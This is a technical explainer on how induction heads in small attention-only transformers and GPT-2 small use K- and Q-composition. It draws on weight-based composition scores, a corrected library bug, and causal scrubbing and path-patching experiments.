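An eigenvector of a matrix W is a vector v that the matrix only stretches or flips, so that Wv = λv, where the number λ is the eigenvalue. If v is a real combination of tokens, its score against itself is v^T W v, which equals λ times the squared length of v. When λ is positive, a query containing this combination gives higher scores to keys that also contain it. In the example, e1 e1^T has eigenvalue 1 along e1, which corresponds to the head that attends to matches, and flipping the sign gives -1, which corresponds to the head that attends away from them.

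The copying score is based on the sum of a matrix's eigenvalues divided by the sum of their absolute values. This ratio can also measure matching in a K-composition term. It is 1 if all the eigenvalues are positive and -1 if all are negative. A random matrix should have about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, and many complex ones, so its ratio should be near 0.

Positive eigenvalues prove neither matching nor copying. Elhage and colleagues explain that the eigenvectors of a matrix need not be at right angles, and when they are not, single tokens can behave quite differently from the eigenvectors. The matrix below, for a vocabulary of two tokens, is an example.

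| | Key preceded by "cat" | Key preceded by "sat" |
|---|---|---|
| Query "cat" | 4 | -3 |
| Query "sat" | 2 | -1 |

The eigenvalues are 1 and 2, so the ratio is 1, its maximum. A query for "cat" favours the matching key, but a query for "sat" gives the wrong key a score of 2 and the right one -1. The eigenvalues guarantee matching only on average, because their sum equals the sum of the diagonal entries, here 4 - 1 = 3.

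A direct count detects this kind of failure. For copying, Elhage and colleagues suggest counting how often a token raises its own probability more than any other token's. *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* (2024) applies the same idea to the path from a first-layer OV circuit to a second-layer QK circuit. Its token matching ratio measures how often an identical token produces the strongest attention along that path. This ratio would be one half in the two-token example.

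### What the two-layer model contained

In the scores as Elhage and colleagues first published them, only K-composition stood out, and only with one first-layer head. That head attends mainly to the previous token, and less strongly to the current token and the one two places back. Several second-layer heads, the induction heads, read its output through their keys. On a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, they attended to the token that had followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. Most of the other heads weren't involved in any substantial composition, so they could do little more than the heads of a one-layer model.

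Elhage and colleagues plotted every head by how positive the eigenvalues were for its K-composition term and for its OV circuit. All the induction heads lay in the extreme corner where both measures are positive. Their K-composition terms therefore favour matches between identical tokens, and their OV circuits copy, as the key route requires.

The researchers argue that the way they selected these heads does not explain the positive eigenvalues. They chose the heads partly for their high K-composition and then examined the K-composition term of the same heads, but a large term could just as well have had negative or mixed eigenvalues. The sign-flipped example supports this argument, since it shows that two pairs of heads can have the same K-score and do opposite things. The selection also gave no reason to expect positive OV circuits.

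Scores from another model's training are consistent with this. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) tracked K-composition scores between first-layer and second-layer heads during training. In the later stages, scores fell between the induction heads and first-layer heads other than the previous-token heads.

### The bug and its correction

After publishing their paper, Elhage and colleagues found an error in a library they had written to speed up calculations with low-rank matrices. Chris Olah, a co-author, explains it in a correction attached to the paper.

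The library relied on a shortcut that is valid for eigenvalues. The products AB and BA have the same nonzero eigenvalues, so a program can move a matrix from the front of a chain to the back. This replaces a 50,000 by 50,000 matrix with a 64 by 64 one. The shortcut also works for the trace, which is the sum of the diagonal entries. The library also used it for the Frobenius norm, where it doesn't work because that norm depends on singular values, not eigenvalues. Olah suggests the programmer may have reasoned about singular values as if they behaved like eigenvalues.

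For K-composition, the intended numerator was

||W_Q^T W_K W_O W_V||_F

where W_Q and W_K belong to the later head and W_O and W_V to the earlier one. The library instead computed one of these:

||W_K W_O W_V W_Q^T||_F or ||W_V W_Q^T W_K W_O||_F

Q-composition and V-composition had analogous errors.

Both mistaken versions contain the product W_V W_Q^T, which the intended one lacks. This product compares what the earlier head picks up with what the later head's query reads. These are the same kind of information in the key route, because the previous-token head picks up a token's identity and the induction head's query contains one, but they may differ in other kinds of K-composition.

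We can see the difference by adding a third dimension, e3. Suppose the induction head's query reads e3 instead of e1, so that W_QK = e3 e2^T. The keys still read everything the previous-token head writes, but the head compares it with unrelated information from e3.

| Pair of heads | Correct K-score | Mistaken K-score | Nonzero eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One sign flipped | 1 | 1 | -1 |
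| Query reads e3 | 1 | 0 | none |

For one-dimensional heads, the mistaken numerator is exactly the absolute value of the eigenvalue. With 64 dimensions the relation is looser, but the tendency is the same. According to Olah, the mistaken measure responded very strongly to the link between a previous-token head and an induction head, and filtered out other composition. The original figure therefore made the model look simpler than it was.

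This partly weakens the answer to the charge of circularity. If the mistaken scores were used to choose the heads, the choice already favoured pairs that compare the same kind of information. The main point of the answer still holds, because the mistaken score, like the correct one, does not depend on the sign of the eigenvalues, so the choice did not favour positive over negative ones.

The bug affected only one figure. In the corrected version, K-composition with the previous-token head is as important as before, but there is also other composition, mainly between two of the induction heads and a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. The claim that only one first-layer head composes significantly is therefore wrong for this model. The additional composition is consistent with what Elhage and colleagues already suggested for other two-layer models, that they match on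 several tokens.

There is a fast way to compute the score correctly. Wang starts from the squared norm, which is itself a trace, so that moving matrices around the chain is legitimate:

||W_QK W_OV||_F^2 = tr(X^T G_Q X G_V)

with X = W_K W_O, G_Q = W_Q W_Q^T and G_V = W_V W_V^T. Each of these matrices has only 64 rows and columns, and the result is exact.

### What the paper's ablation tested

The paper's intervention concerns V-composition and supports the finding that virtual heads contribute little. Elhage and colleagues first ran the model and saved every attention pattern. In a second run they imposed these patterns, recorded each head's output and replaced it with zeros in the residual stream, which left only the direct path from embedding to logits. In each further run they added the outputs recorded in the previous run instead, which allowed paths through one more head. The change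 in loss between successive runs measures the contribution of paths of each length.

Every run used the original attention patterns, so an induction head attended to the right position even when the previous-token head's output was missing from the stream. The experiment therefore could not have detected a dependence on K-composition or Q-composition. The authors point this out and add that variants of the method could isolate those two. The paper's case for K-composition therefore rests on weights and attention patterns, and was tested causally only in later patching experiments on similar small models.

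### From weights to a patching prediction

Analyzing the weights can give a definite prediction for such an experiment. The following procedure combines the steps above with a method from Olsson and colleagues.

1. Run the model on a sample text and measure how much attention each first-layer head pays to the previous token, on average. This is the one step that needs activations.
2. Compute the K-score and the Q-score of every first-layer head with the suspected induction head, and subtract the average for random matrices of the same shapes.
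3. For each first-layer head with a high K-score, compute the eigenvalues of W_E^T W_QK W_OV W_E. Olsson and colleagues combine all earlier heads into one matrix, weighting each by the previous-token attention from step 1. This is useful when several heads share the work.
4. Count how often a token's highest score in that matrix goes to the same token, since positive eigenvalues alone can mislead.
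5. Check in the same way that the induction head's OV circuit copies.

A high Q-score needs a different check. If the earlier head supplies a pointer, the relevant matrix compares positions rather than tokens. In a model that adds position vectors W_P to the stream, as GPT-2 does, this matrix is W_P^T W_OV^T W_QK W_P. Its large entries should lie just above the diagonal, which pairs position 0 with position 1, position 1 with position 2, and so on. If a matrix has entries only there, all its eigenvalues are zero, so the eigenvalue test would miss even a perfect pointer.

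Suppose the K-score is high, the eigenvalues are positive and the count confirms the match. Then, with "dog sat on cat" as the counterfactual, replacing the previous-token head's output in the induction head's key at position 1 should lower the attention from the second "cat" to "sat". Replacing the same head's output in the query should make little difference. If the eigenvalues are negative, patching the key should tend to raise the attention instead.

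The weights even predict the size of the effect on the score before the softmax. For the pure K-composition term it is

A^prev_10 (t_cat^T W t_dog - t_cat^T W t_cat) / 8

where A^prev_10 is the previous-token head's attention from position 1 to position 0, and 8 is the square root of the head dimension, by which transformers divide attention scores. Layer normalization multiplies the result by a factor that a single run can measure. For the two induction heads that also read the head attending to the last several tokens, this prediction covers only part of the match. An experiment on them should patch that head as well, into the key and the query separately, first alone and then together with the previous-token head.

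## Patching the keys and queries of induction heads in small attention-only models

Elhage and colleagues inferred K-composition from weights and attention patterns, without patching keys or queries. In 2022, Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, tested the account by intervening on a similar two-layer model. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, also at Redwood, tested it again in 2023 with a different measure. Both studies began with the textbook account of induction, in which the query comes from the current token, the key from the previous-token head, and the value from the token at the attended position. This account explained only about a third of what the induction heads contribute in both studies, and its claim about the query was the least accurate.

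The model has eight attention heads per layer, with layer norm before each layer, and was trained on OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages. Head 0.0 means head 0 of the first layer, and 1.5 means head 5 of the second. The researchers identified the heads from their attention patterns on "Mrs. Dursley, Mr. Dursley, Dudley Dursley", where "Dursley" consists of the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". At a repeated "urs", heads 1.5 and 1.6 attend to an earlier "ley", as induction heads should. Head 0.0 attends mostly to the previous token.

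The model uses the Shortformer scheme, which rules out the query route, so the experiments could not distinguish between the two routes. They instead measured how much of induction the key route explains on its own and what else enters the keys and queries.

### How causal scrubbing works

Causal scrubbing tests a hypothesis about a model by swapping in activations from other texts where, under the hypothesis, the swap shouldn't matter. The researcher draws a graph of the model's actual computation and a simpler graph of what the model supposedly computes, and states which parts correspond. An algorithm then works backwards from the output. It replaces the activation of each component that is important under the hypothesis with one from another text on which the corresponding part of the simpler graph has the same value. For example, if the hypothesis is that only the previous token matters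 to head 0.0, the head's output at "sat" may come from any text with "cat" just before that position. Components left out of the hypothesis get activations from a random text. The algorithm makes all these swaps at once. If the hypothesis is right, the model's average loss (its penalty for giving the actual next token a low probability) should not change.

Most of the induction experiments needed only the swaps for unimportant parts. Redwood paired each text with one other text, then ran the original along the paths named in the hypothesis and the other text along all remaining paths into the induction heads. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues intervened in essentially the same way and describe path patching as a simpler special case of causal scrubbing.

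Redwood scored only the predictions that follow certain tokens, namely those after which induction tends to help. To find them, the researchers compared two simple predictors. One used only the frequency p with which token B follows token A in the corpus. The other also counted how many earlier occurrences of A in the current text had B after them (m) and how many did not (n). It gave B the probability

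σ(log(p / (1 − p)) + β(m − n))

where σ is the sigmoid function and β is a constant. If "Bond" follows "James" 1% of the time in general but has done so both times in this text, β = 2 raises its probability to 36%. Token A went on the list if the second predictor's average loss after it was lower by at least a small threshold. Redwood did not check whether induction would help in each particular example, so the data also contains repeats that mislead.

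On these examples the model's average loss was 0.160. Feeding the other text to both induction heads raised it to 0.213. Redwood treated the gap of 0.053 as the heads' contribution and reported how much of it each hypothesis preserved:

loss recovered = (0.213 − loss after the swaps) / 0.053

### The textbook account, one input at a time

Redwood first restricted each input separately, leaving the other two intact. Restricting the values to the original token embeddings preserved 90% of the loss gap. Redwood restricted the keys more tightly, to only what head 0.0 picks up from the previous position, with that head's attention pattern taken from the other text. This preserved 79%. Restricting the queries to the embedding of the current token preserved only 51%, and applying all three restrictions together preserved 35%.

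The 79% result is good causal evidence for K-composition, because one first-layer head, reading one token, supplies most of the information needed in the keys. It does not show that the keys depend on this head alone, because the experiment tested sufficiency and other heads could carry the same information.

Redwood asked some of the researchers behind Olsson and colleagues' paper to guess the combined figure. Their guesses were roughly right, so they did not expect the textbook account to do much better than it did.

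Redwood then allowed more information through, step by step.

| What the induction heads may use | Keys | Queries | Values | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook sources only | 79% | 51% | 90% | 35% |
| Also the average effect of all first-layer heads | 86% | 76% | 97% | 62% |
| Also a three-token window for keys and queries | 91% | 87% | 97% | 76% |
| Heads 0.0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 unrestricted in keys and queries | 97% | 98% | 97% | 91% |
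| Three-token window, with 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 reduced to the current token in queries | 91% | 97% | 97% | 86% |
| Also some exceptions in head 0.0's attention | 94% | 97% | 97% | 89% |

In the step to 62%, every first-layer head could contribute, but with attention patterns from the other text. The queries and values could use what those heads write about the current token, and the keys could use what they write about the previous token. The induction heads could not use how first-layer attention varies between texts.

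To reach 76%, Redwood added a window covering the current token and the two before it. This lets the head match on several tokens. It also lets the key depend on the token the head would copy, in case the head performs induction only for some tokens. Three tokens was the smallest window size that captured nearly all of the effect.

The 91% result came from letting four first-layer heads run on the original text without restriction. But an unrestricted head could be passing on any information, so we learn little about the mechanism from this version. Redwood preferred the 86% version, which includes a specific hypothesis about three of those heads.

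The post on the induction experiments gives 89% in its introduction, while Redwood's main post on causal scrubbing gives 86%. The higher figure includes a refinement for cases where head 0.0 does not attend to the previous token. For example, the apostrophe in "I've" takes up two tokens, and at "ve" the head skips them and attends to "I". After "a", it tends to attend two tokens back. Redwood used a short list of such rules to sort positions into typical and atypical, and took head 0.0's attention pattern from another text only if the position there was of the same type. This experiment did use the matching swaps that distinguish causal scrubbing from path patching. It raised the figure for the keys from 91% to 94%. The researchers knew the rules were crude, because using only two types lumped together exceptions that shift attention in different directions.

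### What the queries read

Removing the first-layer heads' output from the induction heads' queries eliminated about half of the induction heads' contribution, more than restricting the keys did. The standard account would not predict this, because it says the query at the second "cat" in "cat sat on cat" needs only the word "cat", which the token's embedding already supplies.

Much of the missing signal came from heads that add no new facts about the text. Heads 0.2 and 0.5, and to some extent 0.1, often attend almost entirely to copies of the current token, including the current position itself. At the last "Democratic" in one text, head 0.2 attended to every "Democratic" so far. In the first layer, values depend only on token embeddings, so all the copies supply the same vector. It makes no difference to the head's output whether its attention stays at the current position or spreads over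 five copies. Leaving layer norm aside, such heads change the input to the query from e_i to

(I + Σ_h a_h W^h_OV) e_i

where I is the identity matrix and a_h is the share of head h's attention that falls on copies of the current token. The result still encodes only "cat", in a different form. During training, the induction head's query matrix presumably adapts to this whole sum, so the bare embedding gives it only part of the signal it normally gets. The patch also adds a misleading signal, because the other text's token arrives through the same heads. The query might then combine "cat" from the embedding with "dog" from the first layer. The 51% may therefore exaggerate how much the query needs these heads.

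Redwood tested this explanation by splitting the output of each of the three heads into two parts: what the head would write if it attended only to the current position, and the remainder. When the queries received the first part from the original text and the remainder from the other text, 97% of the loss gap remained, compared with 98% when the heads were unrestricted. The positions of earlier copies of the token made almost no difference.

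These three heads behave much like duplicate-token heads, and the induction heads' queries use their output, as the query route requires. But the three heads don't supply a pointer, and the induction head still finds its target by comparing the current token with a key that encodes the token before the target. This is Q-composition in the broad sense, but not the query route. A Q-score would not distinguish the two because it ignores attention patterns, and neither would a path patch from a text without the repeat.

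The three-token window adds another kind of Q-composition, in which first-layer heads move the identities of preceding tokens into the query. Allowing this raised the query result from 76% to 87%.

### Path patching on all tokens, and a head that parrots

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues scored every token in the first 300 tokens of 100,000 texts, not only those where induction helps. They used their path patching score, which averages the absolute change in loss on each token. Here 0% means a hypothesis does no better than treating the induction heads as irrelevant.

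| What the induction heads may use | Keys | Queries | Values | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook sources only | 53.3% | 48.7% | 64.1% | 28.2% |
| One token per input, through all first-layer heads | 55.8% | 72.6% | 86.2% | 48.6% |
| Also a three-token window for keys and queries | | | | 55.2% |
| Also the attended token in the keys of head 1.5 | | | | 73.5% |

Queries and values improved greatly once they could use the current token through the first-layer heads, much as in Redwood's experiments. The keys hardly improved. In the textbook version they could use the current token and all earlier ones through head 0.0, while in the next version they could use all eight heads but only the previous token. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues concluded that tokens further back must matter. Head 0.6, which attends to several recent tokens, could supply them. Widening the window to three tokens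 brought the combined figure to 55.2%.

To find out what was still missing, they patched individual texts and marked the tokens where the loss rose or fell. The patched model did worse on names that had already appeared in the text, even where no matching passage preceded them. They proposed that head 1.5 has a second function, which they called parroting. In parroting, a token's appearance alone serves as evidence that it will appear again, and the head attends to tokens in proportion to how often they tended to repeat in the training data. In one article, it repeatedly attended to names such as "Brazil" and "UFC", whatever the current token was.

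Parroting doesn't require composition, because the key only has to encode the token at its own position. Even a one-layer model could do it. When Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues let head 1.5's keys use that token, directly or through the first-layer heads, the combined figure rose from 55.2% to 73.5%. This was the largest gain after the first refinement, and it came from parroting rather than induction. The textbook account therefore falls short partly because these heads also do other things.

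### Why the two studies report different figures

The difference is largest for the keys, where the textbook account scored 79% in Redwood's study and 53.3% in the one by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. Stricter patching can't explain the lower score, because Redwood allowed head 0.0 to use only the previous token, while Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also allowed the current token and all earlier ones.

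Token selection probably accounts for much of the gap. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues scored every token, so they counted a great deal of parroting. They also tried the version with a three-token window on Redwood's selected tokens, and separately on tokens that had appeared earlier in the text and were not among the 200 most common. The unexplained differences they report imply that it explained about 76% on Redwood's tokens and 46% on the repeated ones. Redwood's own version with a three-token window also recovered 76%. The agreement may be partly luck, because the numbers in the path patching paper are not fully consistent. The baseline difference over all tokens is 0.702 in the text but 0.432 in the table. The share explained over all tokens is 55.2% in the text, but the table implies 43.5%.

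The measures differ as well. Redwood compared average losses, so errors in opposite directions can cancel, and misleading repeats make this likely. For example, one text mentions the "Newport Folk Festival" and then the "Newport Jazz Festival". At the second "Newport", the original model wrongly predicts "Folk" by induction, so damaging the induction heads improves the prediction.

Some invented losses show the effect.

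| | Helpful repeat | Misleading repeat | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Induction heads fed another text | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Only the hypothesized paths intact | 2 | 4 | 3 |

The hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss by Redwood's measure, because the average loss is back at 3, but it explains 67% by the per-token measure, because the average absolute difference falls from 3 to 1. *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* found such cancellation in small artificial programs, mainly when the original program itself made errors, as every language model does.

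A commenter on the same post argues for averaging, saying that a model's activations contain random interference, which a good explanation of its average performance need not reproduce. A per-token measure penalises an explanation for missing that noise. As evidence of how a head finds its match, per-token figures are harder to inflate by accident than averages, but they also penalise the textbook account because of noise and parroting.

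The studies' raw losses are not comparable. Losses cannot be negative, so two sets that average 0.160 and 0.213 can differ by at most 0.373 per token on average, but Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report a baseline difference of 0.907 on the tokens they took from Redwood. The studies must have scaled or averaged their losses differently, which would not affect the percentages if the losses differed only by a constant factor.

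It is also unclear how good a given percentage is. In a later comment on the Redwood Research post, a member of the team regretted having thought the meaning of these figures was clear. A low percentage could mean that an explanation is basically wrong, or that it is mostly right but lacks several minor factors. For induction heads, the refinements suggest that the explanation was mostly right, because they kept the match between the current token and the previous-token key. They added other forms of the same token, a longer match, exceptions in one head's attention, and a separate behaviour of head 1.5.

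### Matching on several tokens

*Induction head circuits for longer sequences* examines matches of more than one token in another two-layer attention-only model, distributed with the interpretability library TransformerLens. In the sequence A X B C X D A X, each letter stands for a random token. An induction head that matched only the last token, X, would not favor B over D. The model gave B a probability of 0.065 and D 0.013, so it must also use the A before the final X.

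The first layer has a previous-token head and another head that spreads its attention over the last four or five tokens, peaking two tokens back. If the induction head relies on these two, it should distinguish the passages only while A is within their reach. Adding more shared tokens between A and B, and between C and D, confirmed this.

| Length of each passage | Probability of B | Probability of D | Logit of B minus logit of D |
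|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.064 | 0.001 | 6.13 |
| 3 | 0.065 | 0.013 | 2.65 |
| 4 | 0.056 | 0.029 | 1.37 |
| 5 | 0.052 | 0.044 | 0.32 |
| 6 | 0.047 | 0.049 | −0.14 |

The essay also patches whole heads between this text and a second one in which C replaces the final A, making D the right answer. For three-token passages, both first-layer heads mattered. For four- and five-token passages, the head that attends more widely mattered most and the previous-token head mattered less.

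Patching a whole head normally can't separate the effects of keys and queries, but with these two texts it nearly can. The texts are identical up to the final A, so the keys at the earlier B and D are identical too. The patch changes only what the first-layer heads write from that point on, including at the last position, where the induction head forms its query. Those heads could also affect the logits directly, but because the tokens are random, this direct effect shouldn't favour B over D. The result is good evidence that the query contains the identities of preceding tokens, as Redwood's three-token window suggested. The keys at B and D must contain matching information, or the query would have nothing to match, but this experiment did not patch them.

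The head that attends more widely may write an unordered mixture of recent tokens. An induction head that reads this mixture could confuse a passage with a rearranged version of it. The essay's one test with a rearranged sequence gave a result that is consistent with this idea but not conclusive.

### Building the previous token into the key

Olsson and colleagues approached the keys from the other direction. Instead of removing information from a trained model, they changed the architecture so that each key contains the previous token from the start, and then trained models of different depths. In this "smeared key" design, each head h has a trainable number α^h, and the key at position j becomes

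σ(α^h) k_j + (1 − σ(α^h)) k_{j−1}

The first position keeps its ordinary key. The sigmoid keeps the mixing weight between 0 and 1, so each head can learn how much of the one-position shift to apply to its keys.

A first-layer head can now do induction alone. For example, in "cat sat on cat" with a start token in front, the query "cat" might score 6 against an unmixed "cat" key and 0 against any other. With a mixing weight of 0.1, the key at "sat" is mostly the key of the "cat" before it and scores 5.4, while the two "cat" positions score 0.6 each. The head then puts 97.5% of its attention on "sat". With a weight of 0.5, "sat" and both "cat" positions all score 3, and "sat" gets only 32%. The head therefore has to learn a weight well below one half to perform induction.

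Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. Ordinary one-layer models never developed much of it, while deeper models reached about 0.4 nats (units of loss based on the natural logarithm). With smeared keys, one-layer models did develop in-context learning, and models with two or more layers developed it earlier in training than usual.

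One-layer models thus fail at induction because they cannot get the previous token into the key, and needing this step delays induction in deeper models. The experiment adds nothing to the query, so induction does not require Q-composition. It is weaker evidence about ordinary trained models, which may use additional mechanisms once they have more layers. Olsson and colleagues rate this evidence as medium for small models and weak for large ones.

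### Several previous-token heads for several induction heads

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) mapped the connections in a model where several heads share each role, unlike the single pair of heads in the textbook account. Their task uses pictures of handwritten characters. Each input shows picture A, a label, picture B, another label, and then one of the two pictures again, and the model has to give that picture's label. For example, the answer to A 0 B 1 A is 0. The labels are random in every sequence, so the model can't memorise them.

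The model was a two-layer attention-only transformer with eight heads per layer and rotary position encodings. After training, it reached 99.99% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing between the two labels. In the first layer, heads 1, 2 and 5 attended to the previous token. In the second layer, all eight heads showed some induction, and head 3 was the strongest.

Singh and colleagues tested what the first layer contributes by removing the output of some of its heads while restoring part of the second layer from an intact run. When they restored the attention patterns, any damage had to come through the values. When they restored the values, it had to come through the patterns, which depend on the keys and queries.

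| First-layer heads removed | Accuracy with patterns restored | Accuracy with values restored |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads 1, 2 and 5 | 99.85% | 69.87% |
| The other five heads | 34.27% | 99.32% |
| All eight heads | 55% | 11% |

The previous-token heads serve almost entirely to direct attention, and the other five almost entirely to supply values. V-composition is therefore substantial here, unlike in the model that Elhage and colleagues analyzed. With the attention patterns restored, removing all eight heads did less harm than removing only the other five. The previous-token heads apparently interfere with the values when the other five are missing.

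Singh and colleagues then kept one second-layer head at a time. When they removed single first-layer heads, only head 2 seemed to matter much. Redundancy was hiding the other two. They therefore also removed all first-layer heads except one, with the values restored, so that the attention pattern depended on a single pair of heads. Six pairs proved useful:

- first-layer head 1 with induction head 3;
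- first-layer head 2 with induction heads 1, 2 and 3;
- first-layer head 5 with induction heads 1 and 3.

The pairing of head 2 with head 3 alone reached 90%. Composition scores also showed head 2's strong links to the keys of induction heads 1 and 3, but were otherwise much noisier.

Because this wiring is many-to-many, patching one previous-token head at a time into the keys of head 3 could easily miss first-layer heads 1 and 5, even though each can direct head 3's attention when the others are removed. The effect was milder in Redwood's model, where the key result rose from 79% to 86% once first-layer heads other than 0.0 could also supply the previous token.

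When only the values are restored, the ablations can still damage both the keys and the queries, so they do not separate the effects of the two. The task suggests that the damage to the keys is what matters, because the token before the final picture is a random label. That label does not help find the matching picture, so a previous-token head has nothing useful to add to the query.

A training experiment supports this reading. Singh and colleagues trained a second-layer head whose attention depended on a hand-made input. For A 0 B 1 A, that input was A A 0 B A, which puts the preceding token at the second to fourth positions and leaves the final picture in place. The values came from the original sequence, so the key, query and value had exactly their textbook sources. The head learned the task, and the sudden drop in loss that marks induction forming came after about 75,000 training iterations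 instead of 200,000. A one-token match is always enough on this task. In ordinary text, a longer match can distinguish the relevant passage from other earlier ones, which may be why the induction heads trained on web pages used more than the textbook inputs.

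## GPT-2 small: which heads feed the keys of its induction heads

Unlike the two-layer model that Redwood Research tested, GPT-2 small has position vectors in its residual stream, so its induction heads could find their match through either their keys or their queries. Wang and colleagues patched the keys and the queries of these heads separately while studying how the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They found two heads that feed the keys and no head with a significant effect through the queries.

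### The task and its circuit

Wang and colleagues call the task indirect object identification. Each sentence introduces two names and repeats one as the subject of the main clause, and the model should complete the sentence with the other name. They generated the sentences from 15 templates, using names, places and objects that are each one token long.

The logit difference between "Mary" and "John" averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences. At that value, "Mary" is about 35 times as probable as "John". The correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of the sentences. The counterfactual sentences use three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to".

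The proposed circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend to the first "John", and induction heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend to "went", the token after it. All four write information about where the first "John" was. Four later heads, called S-inhibition heads, carry this information to the final "to", where it enters the queries of the name mover heads. The name movers then attend to "Mary" more than to "John" and copy "Mary" to the output.

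Wang and colleagues traced this chain backwards from the output. They used path patching into the values of the S-inhibition heads and found heads 5.5 and 6.9, whose attention to "went" suggested that they were induction heads. They then looked for the previous-token heads that the key route requires.

### Patching the keys

They patched each earlier head in turn into the induction heads' keys at "went". In the counterfactual sentence above, "went" follows "Bob", so the patched key no longer matches a query for "John". If the induction heads depend on this match, their attention to "went" should fall, the S-inhibition heads should receive a weaker signal, and the logit difference should shrink.

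Two heads, 4.11 and 2.2, had a clear effect through the induction heads' keys, and both attend mainly to the previous token. Keys affect only where a head attends, so the change in the output must come from a change in the induction heads' attention.

A separate test on random tokens, with no names or patching, supports the result. Wang and colleagues ran the model on 100 random tokens followed by an exact repeat and measured each head's average attention to the previous token. Heads 4.11 and 2.2 had the two highest scores in the model. The layers before head 6.9 contain 72 heads, or 2,556 possible pairs, so patching and this test are unlikely to have picked the same pair by chance. On the same sequences, 5.5 and 6.9 were among the five heads with the highest induction scores.

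Wang and colleagues give no effect size for either key path in the text, but their knockout experiments roughly show how much the heads matter. They first replaced every head outside the circuit with its counterfactual average, then did the same to heads in the circuit.

| Heads removed from the circuit | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| 2.2 | 2.28 |
| 4.11 | 1.75 |
| 2.2 and 4.11 | 1.31 |
| All induction heads except 5.5 | 2.12 |
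| All induction heads except 6.9 | 1.46 |
| All induction heads | 0.97 |
| All duplicate-token heads | 0.60 |

Two of the induction heads in this table, 5.8 and 5.9, are less clear-cut. Removing head 4.11 when 2.2 is already gone lowers the logit difference by 0.97, or 27% of the full model's 3.56, and removing 2.2 when 4.11 is already gone lowers it by 0.44, or 12%. Comparisons with the intact circuit are less certain because its logit difference is about 3.1 in the main text, but the knockout results imply 2.62.

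These knockouts remove everything the two heads write at "went", so only the path patching shows that the task depends on these heads partly through the induction heads' keys.

### Patching the queries

Olsson and colleagues had described an induction mechanism in GPT-2 that uses Q-composition. Wang and colleagues therefore ran the same search on the induction heads' queries at the second "John". They report in one sentence, without effect sizes, that they found no significant effect.

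The counterfactual suits this test well because "Charlie" has no earlier copy for a duplicate-token head to point to. The measure detected heads 4.11 and 2.2 in the keys, so it should also have detected a query path of similar importance. The null result is therefore good evidence that no single earlier head has a comparably large direct effect through these queries on this task.

The counterfactual also changes the current name, so the test covers heads that only repeat that name. In Redwood's two-layer model, such heads supplied much of the information used in the queries. No single head seems as important for this in GPT-2 small. This may be because GPT-2 has MLPs, and its first MLP can transform the current token's embedding without attention. Wang and colleagues found that removing the first MLP reversed the sign of the logit difference, while removing any other MLP alone did little.

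Because the softmax saturates, a smaller contribution from the query route could still have gone undetected. In the example sentence, the second "John" can attend to ten positions, including itself. Suppose the key route adds 6 to the score at "went", the query route adds 2, and the other nine positions score 0.

| Routes intact | Score at "went" | Attention to "went" |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 8 | 0.997 |
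| Key route only | 6 | 0.978 |
| Query route only | 2 | 0.451 |

Removing the key route lowers the attention by 0.546, while removing the query route lowers it by only 0.019, although the query route supplied a quarter of the score. Someone who measured only the logit difference could easily report that removing the key route has a clear effect and removing the query route has none.

The search could have missed other contributions to the keys because some senders may be redundant. It patched one head at a time, and the circuit has three duplicate-token heads, including the less precise head 0.10. If each supplied a usable pointer, the other two could have compensated for the patched one. The search would also have missed a pointer that reaches an induction head through an intermediate head, because path patching blocks such indirect routes. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit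 Tracing* (Franco and Crovella, 2024) raises the general concern that patching can miss alternative pathways and cause later parts of a model to compensate. It instead traces connections from a single unaltered run.

The search also could not detect information that is the same in both sentences, such as the comma before the second "John". If a previous-token head writes "preceded by a comma" into the query to help match longer passages, patching that head changes nothing.

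The result also covers only some of GPT-2 small's induction heads. Head 5.1, which had the highest matching score in Li and colleagues' tests, is not part of this circuit and could receive its query information differently. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 could behave differently on other kinds of text.

### What the logit difference can and cannot show

The S-inhibition heads use these induction heads' output as a signal of where the first "John" was. Copying "went" would not help with the task, because it is not a possible answer.

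Wang and colleagues tested this by replacing the outputs of the induction and duplicate-token heads with outputs from other sentences. When the replacement changed the position signal, the logit difference dropped by at least 88% of the amount it dropped when they patched the S-inhibition heads. When the replacement changed the repeated name but kept its positions, the drop was less than 8% of that amount. They did not work out how an induction head turns its attention to "went" into a position signal.

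The effect of patching the keys therefore depends on how much the task relies on this signal, as well as on how much the induction heads rely on head 4.11 or 2.2 to find their match. The duplicate-token heads supply a similar signal, which can reduce the damage when an induction head loses its target. Later heads can also compensate, as the backup name movers do when the ordinary name movers are missing. Measuring the attention from the second "John" to "went" would avoid both problems.

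Heads outside the circuit may also take over some of the matching. Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads whose removal affects the circuit and the full model very differently, and found gaps of up to 3.09 in the logit difference. Each of the four sets they list contains 4.11, 2.2 or both, along with at least one induction head. The circuit therefore seems to leave out some of what the full model can do when these heads are missing.

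The search patched the keys of the induction heads together, so either previous-token head could feed 5.5, 6.9 or both. The knockouts suggest that 5.5 contributes more than 6.9, since the circuit scores 2.12 when 5.5 is the only remaining induction head and 1.46 when 6.9 is. That makes a connection from 4.11 to 5.5 likely, but the paper does not measure it separately.

The patched paths also run through MLPs, which may transform the previous-token heads' output. One MLP lies between 4.11 and 5.5, and three lie between 2.2 and 5.5.

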